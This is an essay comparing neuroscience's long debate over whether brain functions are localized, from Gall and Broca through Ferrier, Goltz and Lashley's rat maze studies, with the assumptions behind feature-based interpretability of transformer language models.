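# What neuroscience's localization debate suggests for feature-based interpretability

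## What is the localization debate, and what do interpretability researchers look for?

The localization debate is a long-running disagreement among neuroscientists about whether mental functions, such as speaking, remembering or recognising a face, belong to particular parts of the brain. In one famous early statement, Paul Broca told the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1861 that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. A similar question has recently come up in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field whose researchers study the parts inside artificial neural networks to work out how the networks compute their outputs.

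A localizationist holds that a given function depends on a particular, identifiable part of the system. On a distributed account, the function depends on many parts at once, each of which also serves other functions. Hardly anyone now holds either view in its pure form. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, urge their field to embrace "anti-localizationism", but they reject the idea that all brain units are interchangeable and expect basic sensory processing to have fairly specialised circuitry. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, analysed brain scans person by person and found that Broca's area contains patches that respond quite specifically to language right beside patches that take part in many kinds of task. The usual compromise, set out in the 2018 paper *How to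 Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, is that areas differ in what they do (segregation) but do it only through their connections with other areas (integration).

Much of the current disagreement is about how localized brain functions are, and which ones. Some of it, though, comes from people answering different questions.

### Place, unit and necessity

Asking whether a function is localized involves at least three questions. The first is where in the system the function sits. The second is what the smallest unit is that means anything by itself, which could be a whole region, a single nerve cell, or a pattern of activity across many cells. The third is whether the function depends on a particular part or whether that part is merely active while the function goes on.

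Reading a printed word shows how much the answers can differ. On the question of place, the evidence supports the localizationist. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) reviews research on the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, that responds more strongly to words than to other things people see. The area lies in roughly the same spot in different people, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have set a region aside for it. The paper's explanation is that the spot already has the right connections, to detailed central vision and to the language system, and that practice then tunes it.

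The unit is much less clear, and has been since the 1890s, when the neurologist Joseph Jules Dejerine proposed a centre for the "optical images of words" and Carl Wernicke replied that the brain stores only letters in visual form. Some modern studies find a gradient along the area, from single letters towards the back, through pairs and triplets of letters, to whole words. Recordings from inside the skull suggest that activity in the area reflects parts of words at first, and distinguishes similar-looking words only after about 250 milliseconds. In the "triangle" model, one of the two leading cognitive models of reading, a word is a pattern over many units, each of which also takes part in other words.

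The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* explains this last option by treating the activity of a group of nerve cells as a vector, a list with one number per cell. Each possible pattern of activity is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are cells, and inputs that the network has learned to group together produce points near one another. If the brain represents words this way, no single cell stands for *yacht*, though a surgeon could still point to the area where the pattern occurs.

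Activity in a brain area also does not show that the area is necessary for a task. In *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area*, Chauhan, McCook and White (2024) scanned 16 adults and found that the area responded more strongly to letter strings than to unfamiliar characters, even when participants were ignoring the strings and watching a small mark for colour changes. That task did not require reading. Skilled readers may process letters automatically, but the response alone does not show that participants needed it to do the task.

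### Damage, stimulation and recording

Neuroscientists study these questions in three main ways. They examine which abilities a person loses when part of the brain is destroyed, pass current through a part to see what changes, and record brain activity while the person does something.

Brain damage gives the most direct evidence of whether a region is necessary for an ability, but the findings depend on which patients are studied. The classic cases of people who lost only their reading entered the literature because they were striking. For *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) recruited 64 stroke patients by lesion site, regardless of symptoms, and tested them on words, objects and faces. Only six had a deficit confined to one category, always words. Another 22 had general problems with recognition, and 21 had no deficit. Poor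 scores on words were associated with damage to a cluster in the left hemisphere, as the classic cases would suggest. However, some patients with damage only on the right also read badly, and the total amount of damage was the strongest predictor overall. Both localizationists and defenders of the distributed account could find some support in these results.

Brains also reorganise after an injury. The 2025 review *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke* describes a man who read fluently and without error three years after a massive stroke on the left side of his brain. During a reading task, his scan showed activity in the fusiform, the relevant strip of cortex, only on the right. The brain regions that a function depends on may therefore change over time, and the brain of a patient tested years after a stroke differs from a healthy one in more than the damaged tissue.

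Electrical stimulation avoids some of this, because it lasts seconds and its effects wear off. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (Marchive, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 38-year-old woman who had electrodes in her brain to investigate her epilepsy. When the researchers passed a small current between two neighbouring contacts at the edge of the word area, her accuracy in reading single words fell from 96.3% to 58%. She could still name pictures, read numbers and write to dictation. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she told them. Current at eleven other sites in the same part of the brain did not impair her word reading.

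Evidence that a function depends on a particular place rarely gets stronger than this, although it comes from one patient, and her team had seen few such cases in almost 20 years. Even this case doesn't settle whether the site handles whole words or smaller units such as letters. When the researchers flashed single letters quickly, her score dropped from 98% to 32%, so the trouble was not confined to whole words. The current also weakened the response to words at 11 of 32 other contacts, most of them nearby, so the site may be one necessary step in a longer pathway.

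Each method has a counterpart in an artificial network. Damage corresponds to ablation, in which a researcher switches off a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and sees what the model can no longer do. Stimulation corresponds to steering, in which the researcher changes the model's internal activity while it runs and watches the output. Recording corresponds to reading activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a common way to read activations, called probing, in which the researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from them. It also mentions attempts to steer a model by strengthening its internal representation of a concept such as honesty.

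The match between the two fields' methods is not exact. In the epilepsy case, the current blocked a function, much as a brief lesion would, whereas steering usually tries to produce a behaviour. Interpretability researchers can also read every activation and rerun the same input with only one component turned off, which no neurologist can do. But a successful probe, like a brain scan, shows that information is present but does not show whether the model uses it.

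### The parts of a transformer

To ask where a language model carries out a function, one needs to know roughly what the possible locations are. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Most interpretability researchers now use the description of transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They developed it using very small models, but large ones have the same basic layout.

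The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the token's residual stream, which passes through all the layers. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read from the stream and add their results to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

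Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token's position to another. If *x*ⱼ is the stream at position *j*, then a head adds this to the stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ

The weights *A*ᵢⱼ determine how much position *i* takes from each position *j* up to and including its own, and the head computes them anew for each text. The matrices *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ, which are fixed after training, determine what information the head copies from those positions and in what form it outputs that information. So which token a head attends to and what it copies from that token are determined separately.

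The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function (for instance, one that turns negative values into zero). The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

The residual stream has no natural axes. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect the 500th number in the stream to mean anything. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which gives researchers some reason to hope that single neurons carry single meanings. The stream also has too few dimensions to keep all the neurons' outputs separate. An MLP layer typically has four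 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

### Features, circuits and the program

The March 2020 essay *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, is the historical statement of what interpretability researchers hope to find inside neural networks. The team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They compared their work to early microscopy and proposed that researchers study a network's smallest parts, as cell biologists had done with organisms, instead of trying to explain the whole network at once.

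Their glossary defines a feature, their basic unit, as a function that gives one number for each input. In practice, they look for it as a direction in a layer's activations. If **a** is the list of activations and **d** is a list of weights of the same length, the feature's strength is the weighted sum **d** · **a** = *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … The essay's features are often single neurons, the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. But the team also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. For these neurons, the team thought that some other direction might be a better unit.

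A direction is a *meaningful* feature if it responds to some property that people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Bereska and Gavves don't accept that restriction, and define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a concept for them. They also call the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", which seems fair. A definition based on human concepts could miss things the model represents that people have no concept for, but if features are irreducible factors, researchers have to show that they can't be broken down further.

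A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The essay's best example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues tested them partly with methods from visual neuroscience. They collected the photographs that activated a neuron most, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see when one detector stopped responding and the next took over. They also examined the weights between neurons directly, which is hardly possible in a brain. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors lying along its own arc, and negative ones from detectors that face the opposite way. They used this rule to set the weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they did not know the role of many smaller connections.

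For language models, the program that grew out of this work comes down to three claims:

1. Features are the units in which a network represents things.
2. Features are, at least roughly, linear directions in the network's activations.
3. Circuits made of features explain the network's behaviour.

The essay groups these ideas a little differently, with features and directions as one claim, circuits as another, and universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks, as a third. The team had only anecdotal evidence for universality and thought circuits research could continue without it. They called all of their claims speculative, and recalled that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, was right that cells are the unit of life but badly wrong about how they form.

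The claims can fail separately. A network might have real units that are not straight directions. Or its units might be straight directions, but its behaviour might depend on so many small connections that no circuit small enough to read accounts for much of it.

Feature-based interpretability also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the localization debate. The direction that represents a feature can involve every neuron in a layer, so a feature can be as spread out as the distributed account holds. But the approach is closer to localizationism in holding that a single identifiable direction stands for curves or for honesty. Much of the later work follows from this combination. Researchers came to suspect that networks hold more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and began to train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. They now dispute whether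 the results are parts of the model or products of the method, and whether single neurons are too muddled to interpret, as was earlier assumed.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wondered whether deep learning was at a transition point like the one the microscope brought to biology. Neuroscientists have been through several such transitions, and their confidence in explanations based on brain regions, cells and patterns of activity has risen and fallen with the evidence. Does their experience support the claim that feature-based interpretability has reached a turning point?

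## Why did scientists come to believe that functions have places in the brain?

The first of these transitions took most of the nineteenth century. In 1800 no anatomist could have shown that any two parts of the cerebrum, the large folded mass at the top of the human brain, did different things. By 1900 most physiologists and neurologists believed it consisted of separate areas with separate functions. In between, the idea became popular, fell into disrepute and came back, with a different kind of evidence each time.

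### Gall's skulls and Flourens's birds

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna and a skilled dissector, held that the mind is a collection of independent faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He listed 27 faculties, including a talent for poetry and an instinct for murder. Gall believed that a strong faculty had a large organ, which pushed the skull outwards, so he thought he could judge people's characters from the shapes of their heads. His assistant Johann Spurzheim spread the doctrine as phrenology.

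The idea went back to Gall's schooldays, when he noticed that some classmates with good memories had prominent eyes. He later collected more than 120 skulls and looked for bumps that went with striking talents or vices. According to a history on the educational website Serendip Studio, this method required him to assume that the skull follows the shape of the brain beneath it, that abilities are innate and fixed, and that the strength of an ability reflects the size of its organ in the brain. Gall could not test any of these assumptions by comparing people's heads with their characters.

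His choice of cases added to the problem, because anyone who starts with a few people who have bulging eyes and good memories, then looks for more, will find some. When a head did not fit, a phrenologist could always say that another faculty was holding the first in check. Testing the claim about skulls required measuring many heads without selecting them to fit it. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi did this in 2018, using thousands of MRI scans, and found no support for the claim.

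Gall's sharpest critic, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens, had a much better method. In the 1820s he removed parts of the brains of living animals, mostly birds, and compared their behaviour before and after. *Goltz against cerebral localization* (Gamboa, 2020) describes him as the first scientist to do this systematically. Some of his results favoured localization. Birds without a cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the brain, lost their balance and coordination, and damage to the medulla, at the top of the spinal cord, killed them. But he found no such division within the cerebral hemispheres. When he gradually sliced them away, all of a bird's faculties seemed to weaken together, wherever he started. If he stopped early enough, they all returned together. He concluded that the hemispheres act as a whole.

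That was a reasonable reading of what he saw. But a pigeon's hemispheres are small and smooth, without the folds of a human cortex (the cerebrum's outer layer), and Flourens was checking for coarse abilities, such as whether the bird still saw, ate or moved on its own. He also could not learn anything about speech from pigeons. Still, no one seriously challenged his view until 1861.

### Broca's patients

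The challenge came from the case of Leborgne, who had lived for 21 years in the Bicêtre hospital near Paris. He could say almost nothing except "tan", though he seemed to understand much of what people said to him. He died a few days after coming under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca, who found a large cavity in his left frontal lobe. The damage covered several folds of the cortex, but Broca judged that it had started in the third frontal convolution, a fold low on the side of the lobe. Leborgne had lost his speech years before his other symptoms appeared, so Broca took that fold to be the seat of speech.

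A second patient, Lelong, who had only a few words left, had damage in much the same place. *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgery, counts 12 more patients in the following years. By 1863 Broca had also noticed, without looking for it, that the damage was on the left in case after case. His evidence was better than Gall's in this respect, because the two hemispheres look nearly alike, and someone picking cases to support a speech centre in the frontal lobes would have had no reason to prefer the left.

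Many doctors remained unconvinced. When Broca spoke at a scientific meeting in Norwich in 1868, most of the British practitioners there opposed him, and part of the discussion was about how much weight to give exceptional cases.

Broca kept the brains of his first two patients whole, so Dronkers and colleagues could scan them with MRI for a 2007 paper. In both brains, the damage went much deeper than the surface Broca had examined and reached a long bundle of fibres that connects the front of the hemisphere with regions further back. The damage in Lelong's brain also spared part of what is now called Broca's area. The two cases on which the localization of speech was founded therefore cannot show that surface damage alone caused the patients' loss of speech.

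### Electricity

Broca could study only the damage his patients already had. Physiologists wanted to choose which part of the brain to study, but most believed that the cortex did not respond to stimulation. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, working in Berlin, showed that it did. They applied electrodes to the exposed brains of dogs and found that current at particular spots made particular muscles contract. As Gamboa explains, a stronger current at the same spot made more muscles contract, so Fritsch and Hitzig kept the current weak and moved the electrodes around to find the extent of each area. Stimulating one spot contracted the muscles that extend the foreleg, and stimulating another contracted muscles in the hind leg.

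David Ferrier, a Scottish physician at King's College London, took up the method in 1873 and extended it to several species, most importantly monkeys. He also destroyed the areas he had stimulated. If current at one spot moved the arm, and destroying that spot paralysed the arm, then two different methods linked that spot to arm movement. In Berlin, Hermann Munk removed small pieces of the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, from a series of dogs. He reported that removing one patch left dogs able to see but not to recognise what they saw.

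Critics accepted that the muscles moved but disputed that the cortex was moving them, since nobody could tell how far the current spread. *New York Academy of Medicine*, a nineteenth-century report of a medical meeting, describes an experiment in which Dupuy burned away the relevant convolutions. When he irritated the scar a month later, the muscles responded just as they had when the brain was intact. If that was right, the current might have been acting on something beneath the cortex. Destroying tissue, as Ferrier did, was one way around the problem, because a lesion does not spread like a current. But a lesion can have effects elsewhere in the brain, and the most determined opponent of localization built his case on those effects.

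### The London congress of 1881

Friedrich Goltz, professor of physiology at Strasbourg, agreed that the parts of the cerebrum are not all equivalent, but he denied that it contains small, sharply bounded centres. His experiments look cruder than Ferrier's. In the early ones, he drilled holes in dogs' skulls and washed out brain tissue with a jet of water, and he did not perform autopsies to find out what he had removed.

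Gamboa argues that Goltz's method was deliberately crude. If the brain were a set of centres, a jet that never destroyed quite the same tissue twice should have left different dogs with different deficits. Goltz operated on 51 dogs in one series and saw much the same symptoms throughout. An operation can disrupt healthy tissue elsewhere, so he accepted a lost ability as evidence of what an area did only if the loss was permanent and occurred in every case. He gave far more weight to abilities that survived, because if an animal can still see after losing an area, that area cannot be the only one that supports sight. The same reasoning applies when researchers switch off part of a language model, provided that the part is really gone.

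Goltz and Ferrier spoke at the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Tyler and Malessa (2000), in *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*, report that Goltz criticised the localizationists for disagreeing about where the centres were and for failing to explain why animals recovered. He claimed to have removed most of the grey matter from both hemispheres of a dog, including all the supposed motor and sensory areas. The dog was clumsy and its senses were dull, but it was neither paralysed nor blind.

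*Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, an account from February 1882, gives Ferrier's answer. He did not dispute Goltz's observations, but suggested that a dog might need only the structures beneath the cortex to behave as Goltz described. He also warned against drawing general conclusions from one species. He then described monkeys in which he and his colleague Gerald Yeo had made small, well-defined lesions with a hot wire. Antiseptic treatment had kept the animals healthy long enough to show that their deficits lasted.

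The audience then went to King's College to see the animals. Goltz's dog had large gaps in its skull but otherwise seemed nearly normal, and more intelligent than Goltz's description had suggested. Ferrier had destroyed the left motor area of one monkey nearly seven months earlier, and it had not been able to use its right arm since. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot exclaimed, "C'est un malade!" ("It's a patient!"). A second monkey took no notice when someone fired percussion caps close to its head.

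The demonstrations could not decide between the two men, because dogs might differ from monkeys, or the lesions might differ in extent or depth. Unusually, they then agreed to have the dog and the paralysed monkey killed, and handed both brains to a committee of Klein, Langley, Purser and Schäfer. The monkey's lesion was where Ferrier had predicted. In the dog, considerable parts of the grey matter had survived, including parts that Ferrier regarded as motor centres, so the dog's ability to walk was no longer evidence against him.

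The detailed anatomy took until 1883. In *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain*, Langley complained that the woodcuts in the preliminary report were full of errors and that the committee had never approved them. One showed a thick mass of scar tissue as uninjured cortex, which made the dog's injury look smaller than it was. Goltz's claim still fails, but readers who relied on the pictures saw a more one-sided result than the committee had found.

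This was still a good way to settle a dispute, because both men had said beforehand what the brains would show and other people examined them. But it settled only whether this dog had lost the areas that Goltz said it had lost, and did not explain why so many animals recover.

Goltz went on to remove both occipital lobes from a dog and lay sheets of white paper on the floor. His healthy dogs trampled over the paper, but this one walked round it, and when blindfolded it was reluctant to move at all. He concluded that the dog could see but did not recognise things. In 1892 he reported on dogs that had lost the whole cerebrum, one of which he kept alive for 18 months. He believed he had found evidence in these dogs of every function his opponents had assigned to the cerebrum.

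Even the motor area, the localizationists' best case, gave Goltz some support. *Progress in Neurology* (1902) describes experiments by Charles Sherrington and Albert Grünbaum on chimpanzees, orang-utans and gorillas. They found the motor areas laid out along one fold in the order of the body, from the face at the bottom to the leg at the top. Removing the arm or leg area paralysed the limb, but the paralysis disappeared in about five weeks, so by Goltz's standard it would not have counted as evidence for localization.

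That standard was too strict. A region may normally carry out a function even if other regions can learn to do it later, and localizationists explained recovery in roughly this way. Goltz replied that they were giving up their own doctrine without noticing. He had a point, and the problem remains. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that a second region that takes over a lost function would be expected to get worse at its original function, but there seem to be few reports of this in patients.

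### From symptoms to functions

Goltz's opponents had direct evidence that symptoms were localized. To conclude that functions were localized too, they had to assume that an area's function is whatever the animal can no longer do after losing that area. Gamboa argues that they never tested this assumption.

The London physician John Hughlings Jackson had already warned in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. Some of his patients could not produce a sentence when they wanted to but could still swear when they were upset, so they had not lost speech entirely. Damage may also abolish an ability by cutting the connections between the regions that produce it, and the scans of Leborgne's brain do not rule this out in his case.

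Jackson disagreed with Flourens. He had watched epileptic fits begin in a finger and move up the arm, and had inferred that the brain represents movements in an orderly way. He thought the nervous system works in levels, with higher levels representing again, in more complex combinations, what lower ones represent. "I am neither a universaliser nor a localiser," he wrote, and complained that people had attacked him as both.

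In 1874, the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. They had damage in the upper part of the temporal lobe, well behind Broca's area. Wernicke proposed that only simple functions have places in the brain. He thought the temporal area stored the sounds of words and Broca's area stored the movements for saying them, while language as a whole depended on both areas and the fibres between them.

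Wernicke's proposal led to a prediction that neither Gall nor Flourens could have made. A patient with damage to the connecting fibres alone should understand speech and talk fluently but often use the wrong words. Neurologists later described patients of roughly this kind. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* credits Wernicke with effectively ending the search for the places of whole faculties. So the localization that scientists accepted by 1900 was much more modest than the one they had rejected in the 1820s, with centres for functions such as moving an arm or hearing a word but not for faculties such as poetic talent.

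### How localization won

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star thought that experiments alone could not explain why this view became so dominant. In her dissertation, *Scientific theories as going concerns* (1983), she asked how a theory with so many unresolved anomalies could dominate medicine and physiology for so long. She drew on 19 of Ferrier's laboratory notebooks, patient records from the National Hospital and medical journals of the time. She later set out her account in the book *Regions of the Mind* (1989).

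Star finds part of the answer in the researchers' daily work. Ferrier often could not tell whether a monkey's paralysis came from the lesion or from the shock of the operation. Sleepy hospital attendants tried to write down by candlelight which muscles twitched first in a fit. Published results left out most of this uncertainty. Researchers also combined different kinds of evidence, which Star calls triangulation. Ferrier could support a doubtful result in a monkey by pointing to one of Jackson's patients, and a neurologist with a puzzling patient could point to Ferrier's monkeys.

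Whether agreement between the two kinds of evidence strengthens a theory depends on how independent they are. If a neurologist and a physiologist separately locate a function in the same part of the brain, their agreement is strong evidence. It is much weaker if each used the other's map to interpret an ambiguous case, which was hard to avoid in a small group of London colleagues.

Scientists also had institutional reasons to accept localization. Medicine was dividing into specialities, and a theory that linked symptoms to places in the brain gave neurologists and surgeons a shared body of expertise. British physiologists had little support of their own, and the movement against animal experiments opposed both them and the doctors. After the congress, campaigners had Ferrier summoned to court. *The Charge Against Professor Ferrier Under the Vivisection Act*, a report from November 1881, records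 that the case was dismissed.

Localization was also clinically useful. In 1884 the London surgeon Rickman Godlee removed a brain tumour that his colleague Hughes Bennett had located from the patient's symptoms alone. The patient died of an infection about a month later, but the tumour was where Bennett had said it would be. The theory that the brain acts as a whole gave surgeons no way to decide where to open the skull.

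Star describes the resulting theory as robust, because people in many lines of work could use it, and obdurate, because they had built it in ways that outsiders could not easily repeat. Each part of the theory also became harder to question separately as the parts came to depend on one another.

Localization may have won simply because the experiments were very good. Tyler and Malessa attribute the victory to Ferrier's demonstration and see the growth of brain surgery as one of its consequences. Events in Germany partly support them. German researchers paid little attention to Broca during the 1860s and took up localization in large numbers only after Fritsch and Hitzig's discovery. The influence of London hospitals and British campaigners cannot explain that change. The map's usefulness to surgeons also depended partly on its accuracy, since Godlee would have found no tumour if the map had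 been badly wrong.

Star can accept all of this, because she asks how people came to rely on the theory and sets aside whether it was true. The motor map won acceptance largely through experiments that people in several countries could repeat. But the wider belief that every mental function must have such a place went well beyond those experiments, and Star's account seems to explain it better. Munk, for example, recalled that localization had been "a physiological postulate" for him when he began. He had reasoned that if the experiments had not yet proved it, the reason could only be that nobody had varied the place and size of the removals enough. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley varied both, in rats, to find out where the brain stores a memory.

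## Why did Lashley find no single place for memory?

Lashley was searching for the engram, the German zoologist Richard Semon's name for the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Many psychologists of the time thought that learning a habit connected a sense organ to a muscle through particular nerve cells. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, compared this theory to a telephone system, in which particular wires connect two telephones. If the theory were true, destroying the right part of the brain should remove one habit and leave the others intact.

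Lashley learned his method from Shepherd Franz, a psychologist who in 1902 had trained cats to escape from a puzzle box and then removed parts of their cortex. According to *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, the cats forgot how to escape only after damage to the frontal lobes, but some of them relearned it quickly. Franz concluded that other parts of the brain could take over from the missing ones.

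### The maze experiments

Lashley published his main results in his 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. He destroyed different parts of the cortex in different rats, from a few per cent of its surface to more than half. After each rat died, he sliced its brain, drew the damage on a standard diagram and worked out the percentage of the cortex that was missing.

Lashley operated on some rats before they learned mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. Other rats learned the eight-alley maze before the operation, so that he could see what they forgot. *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) describes the procedure for this second group. Each rat ran the maze five times a day until it made ten runs in a row without an error. Ten days later it had to reach the same standard again, and then Lashley operated. After another ten days he retrained it until it made ten perfect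 runs or had tried 150 times.

In the first group, the more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made while learning. The correlation was 0.86 for the maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for the one with three and 0.30 for the one with one (1 would be a perfectly regular relation and 0 none). The hardest maze was 6.5 times as difficult as the easiest for healthy rats and 20.6 times for injured ones. Memory for a maze learned before the operation followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.51 for eight alleys and about zero for one. Lashley reported that no rat forgot much if it had lost less than 10% of its cortex, and that serious forgetting was rare below 15%.

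The location of the damage seemed to make no difference. When Lashley grouped the rats by the area most affected, equal amounts of damage led to roughly equal numbers of errors across the groups.

### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley summed up these results in two principles. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part of a functional area to carry out the function of the whole area, with or without some loss of efficiency. Mass action is the rule that efficiency falls as more of the area is destroyed. Together they imply that the harm done by a lesion *L* depends only on its size:

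harm(*L*) = *f*(|*L*|), where *f* increases with |*L*|

Lashley applied these principles only within a functional area and only to complex abilities, so his view was more limited than Flourens's similar-sounding claim that the hemispheres act as a whole. He accepted that damage to the visual cortex, and only there, makes rats forget how to tell a bright alley from a dark one. He thought there was "every degree of specialization" in the brain, and that the maze habit was an extreme case in which the functional area was the entire cortex.

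Because the amount of tissue mattered and its location did not, Lashley drew the much bolder conclusion that memory is "not a function of individual cells" but a property of the total mass of tissue. He had also cut the connections between areas without removing much tissue, and rarely saw any effect. The most capable rat he studied had a cut running the length of each hemisphere. He suggested that a habit might be a pattern that different cells could carry at different times, as letters move across the lamps of an electric sign.

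Lashley and his colleague L. E. Wiley repeated the maze experiment on a larger scale for the ninth of his *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933). They trained 127 injured rats and 60 healthy ones. Each rat learned a maze with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and nearly all of them then learned the same second maze. Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors, and whoever measured the lesions did not know how the rats had performed.

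Mass action held up well. Errors in the shared maze followed the curve

*E* = 38.39 × *e*^(0.0698*L*)

where *L* is the percentage of cortex destroyed, so they doubled with roughly every ten percentage points. There was no threshold below which damage was harmless.

However, brain damage no longer had a greater effect on harder mazes. The longest maze was 5.5 times as hard as the shortest for healthy rats and 5.6 times as hard for injured ones. The correlation between damage and errors fell from 0.80 to 0.60 as the mazes got longer. Lashley and Wiley pointed out that all four mazes required the same alternation of left and right turns, whereas the 1929 mazes had differed in plan, and that the earlier experiment had included more rats with very large lesions. Textbooks still present the greater effect on harder mazes as one of Lashley's main findings, although his own larger experiment did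 not support it for mazes that differ only in length.

Individual rats also varied widely. Two of the rats that learned the 12-alley maze had each lost about 19% of their cortex, but one made 99 errors after its first run and the other made 1,735. Lashley and Wiley could not explain such differences by the location or depth of the damage.

In 1950, after 33 years of this work, Lashley published "In Search of the Engram". According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, and that a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. He joked that the evidence sometimes seemed to lead to the "necessary conclusion" that learning was impossible.

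### Could a maze have several local parts?

The psychologist Walter Hunter offered a simpler explanation in 1930, and Ivan Pavlov made the same point. A rat can use several senses to learn a maze. If it loses the brain area for one of them, it can still use the others, though it will do less well. No single lesion would then abolish the habit, and bigger lesions would do more harm because they would remove more kinds of cue.

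Suppose that a rat finds its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A separate quarter of its cortex handles each sense, and each sense supplies a quarter of the cues. Losing the visual quarter removes only the visual cues, so the rat's performance falls to 75%. Losing any other quarter has the same effect, and losing any two reduces performance to 50%. If the cues are spread evenly within each area, destroying a fraction *f* of the cortex leaves 1 − *f* of the performance wherever the damage is, which fits Lashley's results well.

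Plotting these rats' scores against lesion size would show exactly the pattern that mass action and equipotentiality predict, even though every function in the example is strictly local and no area can take over for another.

Hunter's explanation could still hold even though Lashley's real curve was not a straight line. By the 1933 equation, losing a quarter of the cortex multiplies a rat's errors by about 5.7. Four local areas would produce the same curve if losing each one multiplied the errors by that amount. The example can also explain why damage made so little difference in the easiest maze of 1929. If any one sense is enough to learn a maze with a single blind alley, a rat can lose three areas and still do well.

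Telling the two theories apart requires testing each cue separately. In a maze where only sight helps, losing the visual area should severely impair performance, and losing the touch area should have no effect. An overall score cannot show this difference. Researchers who switch off parts of a language model and measure only its average performance have the same problem, and some models also partly compensate for the loss.

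Lashley did try to separate the senses. He blinded rats that already knew a maze, and they ran it as well as before. He then removed the visual cortex from rats that had been blind throughout training, and they lost the maze habit. The visual cortex must therefore have done something besides process sight. This answers the simplest version of Hunter's objection well, though the visual cortex might still have had a second, equally local function.

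*Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* (Tizard, 1959) describes two experiments whose results differed from Lashley's. In 1941 Finley removed about 10% of the cortex in rats, all within the visual area, and found that they learned mazes in the dark as well as healthy rats did. The next year Pickett trained blind rats in a maze they had to learn by the feel of their movements. Damage towards the front of the brain made them forget some of the maze, but damage to the visual area had little effect. Tizard thought that reconciling these results with Lashley's would require further experiments.

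Even Lashley's own data showed signs of local differences. Lashley and Wiley selected 51 rats whose damage was mostly confined to one of four areas and averaged about 16% of the cortex. In the shared maze, rats with damage to the motor, touch or visual area averaged between 154 and 173 errors, compared with 92 for rats with damage to the auditory area and 33 for healthy rats. Because the scores varied so much, Lashley and Wiley called their evidence on equipotentiality inconclusive.

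Thomas later reanalyzed the 1929 figures on forgetting, sorting the rats by the size and location of their lesions. Among those missing between 11.6% and 14.9% of their cortex, the five with damage where the parietal and occipital areas meet, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after the operation, while the four with little or no damage there did not. Size still mattered to some extent, because lesions of under 5% in the same region did no harm.

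These groups were very small, so Thomas and Weir (1975), in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, ran a new experiment with 22 rats and Lashley's maze. Rats forgot part of the maze after small parietal lesions, of 5% to 10% of the cortex, and after lesions on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Lesions at the frontal pole, similar in size to the parietal ones, made no difference. The effects were modest compared with those of Lashley's largest lesions, but equipotentiality predicts that equal lesions in the parietal cortex and at the frontal pole should do equal harm.

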